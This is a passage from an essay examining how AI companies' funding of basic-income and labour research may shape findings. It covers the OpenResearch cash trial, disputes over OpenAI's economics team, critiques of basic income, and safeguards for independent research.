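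The publicity was less balanced than the papers. OpenResearch wrote in its summary that understanding the limits of cash "is just as important as understanding the benefits", but its list of key findings mentioned that savings had increased and omitted that debts had too. The Economic Security Project went much further in *New OpenResearch Results Further Prove Guaranteed Income's Critical Role in Supporting Families* (2024), saying the findings showed the power of cash in "boosting income" and encouraging entrepreneurship. But recipients' incomes rose only because of the payments, and the trial found no clear effect on starting a business.

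Organisations that run cash programmes also have an interest in the results. Gerena (2024), who leads one of them, UpTogether, argued in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* that the study supported large and immediate investment in cash payments, and disagreed with OpenResearch's call for more studies. Further research was still needed after these results.

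Even with these protections, readers cannot tell whether a different funder would have asked a different question. For the same $40 million, researchers could have compared cash with guaranteed jobs or wage insurance.

### Who chooses the projects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have more control over their own grant programmes. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* that Anthropic's in-house economists would choose the winners of its 2025 grants. A company policy official said Anthropic wanted to be "politically agnostic" and to fund people with a range of views.

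Anthropic itself set the five priorities for the $200 million fund. It does not say in its research agenda who will select the projects or whether it can review findings before publication. A grant contract could settle both points, but outsiders cannot judge how independent the research will be until Anthropic publishes the terms.

The list of topics is broader than a purely self-interested company would choose. It includes studies of who would bear the cost of taxes on computing power, tokens and automation, and experiments in which workers help decide how their employer uses AI. It omits competition law, collective bargaining rights and limits on how quickly companies release more capable models. Researchers can propose ambitious projects outside the list, but Anthropic says it is more likely to fund projects that fit it. The awards will show whether Anthropic funds work that could lead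 to tighter rules on AI companies.

Alongside its small grants, OpenAI runs the Economic Research Exchange, which it describes as "independent inquiry", with support from the company's own economics team. The first group has 14 projects. One participant is Edward Miguel, a co-author of the study that estimated the $2.50 multiplier in Kenya. OpenAI does not say in its description of the programme whether it can delay or veto a paper. The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that this matters a great deal, since respondents lost the most trust when a company supplied the data and could review the results.

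### The departures from OpenAI's economics team

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economics team had left partly over this. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote of a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

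OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). The reply does not address whether the company held back particular findings. WIRED relied on four people close to the situation, and Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, does not identify a finished study that OpenAI blocked. The claim that the team had become more guarded is credible, but the public evidence does not show how much research the company suppressed, if any.

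The structure of OpenAI's economic research team gives some reason for concern. Its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control. Chatterji took over the economics researchers in 2024, when the policy researcher Miles Brundage left and OpenAI broke up his team, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage had complained about limits on what he could publish. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be right, but it is also one that a public affairs department would want to release.

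The dispute concerns OpenAI's employees, not the outside researchers the company funds. University economists can keep their jobs if OpenAI dislikes a paper, though they may lose access to the company's data. The OpenResearch team was even freer, because most of its authors worked at universities and its best data came from state agencies and its own surveys.

### Does the promise of cash serve the companies?

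Apart from the concern that sponsorship biases findings, some critics object to how AI leaders' support for basic income affects politics, even if all the research is sound.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that supporters of basic income accept too readily that most people will have little to contribute. They think governments and companies can still steer technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Amodei's warnings about entry-level jobs could encourage this fatalism, and they also advertise how powerful Anthropic's products are. Albergotti reports that Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said OpenAI had seen no evidence of entry-level jobs being replaced wholesale. But Anthropic's policy plan begins with measures to keep people in work and leaves basic income until last, so Acemoglu and Johnson's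 criticism applies less to that plan than to Elon Musk's promise that work will become optional.

Abdalla and Abdalla warn that companies use research grants to look socially responsible. At a 1990 trial, tobacco companies showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools they had supported. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have the same intentions, because the tobacco industry's motives came out only when lawsuits exposed its internal documents. They also accept that technology has probably done society more good than harm, which few people would say of cigarettes. A study can improve a company's image and still be useful, so the company's motive does not settle whether researchers should take its money.

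A related worry is that talk about cash draws attention away from regulation. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), which has the same lead author as the social media study, argues that evidence of harm can lead to rules that cut profits, which gives companies a reason to fund distractions. It cites soda makers that paid for misleading accounts of sugar's effects on health. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported research on income without taking a common position on regulation, so their lobbying gives mixed evidence for this worry. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been one of the main backers of a political group that sees most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Anthropic lobbied against a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI.

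Other critics focus on labour and ownership. In a 2016 column for the Observer, the writer Evgeny Morozov argued that a basic income would make insecure gig work easier to tolerate, while the technology companies that praised the idea avoided the taxes needed to fund it. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, called the policy "Silicon Valley's latest scam" in 2018 because people would get money to spend as customers while the companies kept the assets. Altman's shift towards public ownership partly addresses Rushkoff's objection, though the stake that OpenAI discussed was only 5% of the company.

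Supporters reply that a secure income strengthens workers because they can refuse bad jobs. The OpenResearch trial found no improvement in recipients' pay or working conditions. It could not test what would happen if every worker in a town had the same security, which might force employers to compete harder for staff.

The argument about dependence is the strongest of these criticisms. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed their work and taxes. If AI does the work, that reason disappears, and people would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controls the money. They mainly compare this to oil-rich states. Norway has remained democratic with oil wealth, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Even Alaska's popular dividend was easy to cut. The governor vetoed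 about half of it in 2016.

If a company or its charity made the payments, people would depend more directly on the company. The chair of the OpenAI Foundation has said that the foundation's stake in OpenAI will give it more to donate as the company succeeds, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Any charity that relies on the foundation's grants would have a reason to want OpenAI to do well. Altman also sits on the foundation's board, and Inside Philanthropy says this has raised sharp questions about the foundation's independence. Tax funding and a legal right to the payment would protect recipients better, although legislators can repeal both.

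### The companies' defence

One reply is that companies should help pay for research on a problem they may cause. Governments already apply this principle to pollution, usually by charging the polluter and letting someone else decide how to spend the money. This is a good argument for making AI companies contribute, but not for letting them choose the projects.

Governments have paid for large trials, though some defenders of sponsorship say they have not. The American government funded the negative income tax experiments, Finland and Ireland funded their own trials, and many American cities used federal pandemic relief to run pilots, as Corinth and Mayhew (2026) note. The defenders' claim is more convincing when limited to large trials in the United States that last several years. Only four of the 30 American trials that Corinth and Mayhew examined had at least 500 recipients, and of those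 four, only OpenResearch's lasted three years. Without private donors, Americans would know much less about how people respond to several years of cash payments.

The companies also point out that they have proposed taxes on themselves. Amodei suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax to pay for income support, and OpenAI has made similar proposals. These proposals make it harder to argue that the companies only want to avoid paying. But a proposal costs a company nothing until legislators pass it, and a tax on the whole industry would not put one company behind its rivals. Robert Reich, whom Knight quotes, says the real question is where the political will is going to come from. An AI company could supply some of it by lobbying for a specific bill and tax rate.

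### The AI Pledge for Humanity

Some supporters of basic income say the people building AI have done far too little. The AI Pledge for Humanity, which has more than 1,000 signatures, accuses those who see the economic effects coming of failing "to act accordingly". It argues that when AI's builders do not invest seriously in preparing for the disruption, everyone else concludes the problem cannot be urgent.

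Signatories promise to put a meaningful part of any AI-related earnings towards an "AI dividend", a permanent and unconditional income for everyone. They also agree to support cash programmes and campaign for a UBI. The signatories include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Nobel-winning economist Vernon Smith and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic.

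Altman's $14 million and Anthropic's $200 million show that AI developers have contributed some money, but whether they have invested "seriously" depends on the comparison. Anthropic's fund is large for this area of research but tiny compared with the company's sales.

The pledge has a similar weakness, because it sets no amount or deadline for giving. Someone who made $100 million from AI shares could give $10,000 and claim to have kept the promise. The pledge also calls for support for pilots that "demonstrate how an AI dividend can unleash human potential". A pilot designed to demonstrate a benefit is a poor test of whether the benefit exists.

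### Safeguards

Funders can reduce these problems without refusing company money. The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation set up in 1980 to study air pollution, is a good model. For decades the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each paid about half of its core budget, while independent scientists chose and reviewed the studies. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that largely confirmed a link between fine-particle pollution and early death, a finding that was unwelcome to carmakers.

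Independent selection is not enough if a company controls the data. In 2018, the Social Science One project began giving academics access to Facebook data, with charitable foundations paying for the research. Three years later, Facebook admitted that it had left about half of its American users out of some of the data. AI companies hold similar records of how people use their models at work, so a fund for research on AI and jobs would need a way to check the records those companies provide.

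Funders can write other protections into their grant rules. Arnold Ventures' *Open Science Guidelines for Research Grants* requires researchers to register a trial before it starts and to share their data, code and results. Private funders like Arnold Ventures can set these conditions without waiting for a law.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Dependence on one company | Companies in the same industry may want the same results |
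| Independent selection | A company picking friendly researchers | The company may still set the topics or control the data |
| Right to publish | Suppression of unwelcome findings | The company may not fund the same team again |
| Preregistration and open data | Selective analysis and reporting | The research may still ask a convenient question |
| Public co-funding | Neglect of questions companies dislike | Governments have interests too, and may cancel a trial |

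Publicly funded research also needs these protections. Barrios and colleagues cite findings that government-funded studies report larger economic benefits from government spending, and that papers by central bank staff report larger benefits from central bank policies. Governments can also cancel a trial early, as Ontario's did. A fund that combined company, government and charitable money would at least have sponsors with different interests.

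A right to publish is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise in every grant contract that researchers may publish whatever they find without the company's approval, whereas a pooled fund could take years to negotiate.
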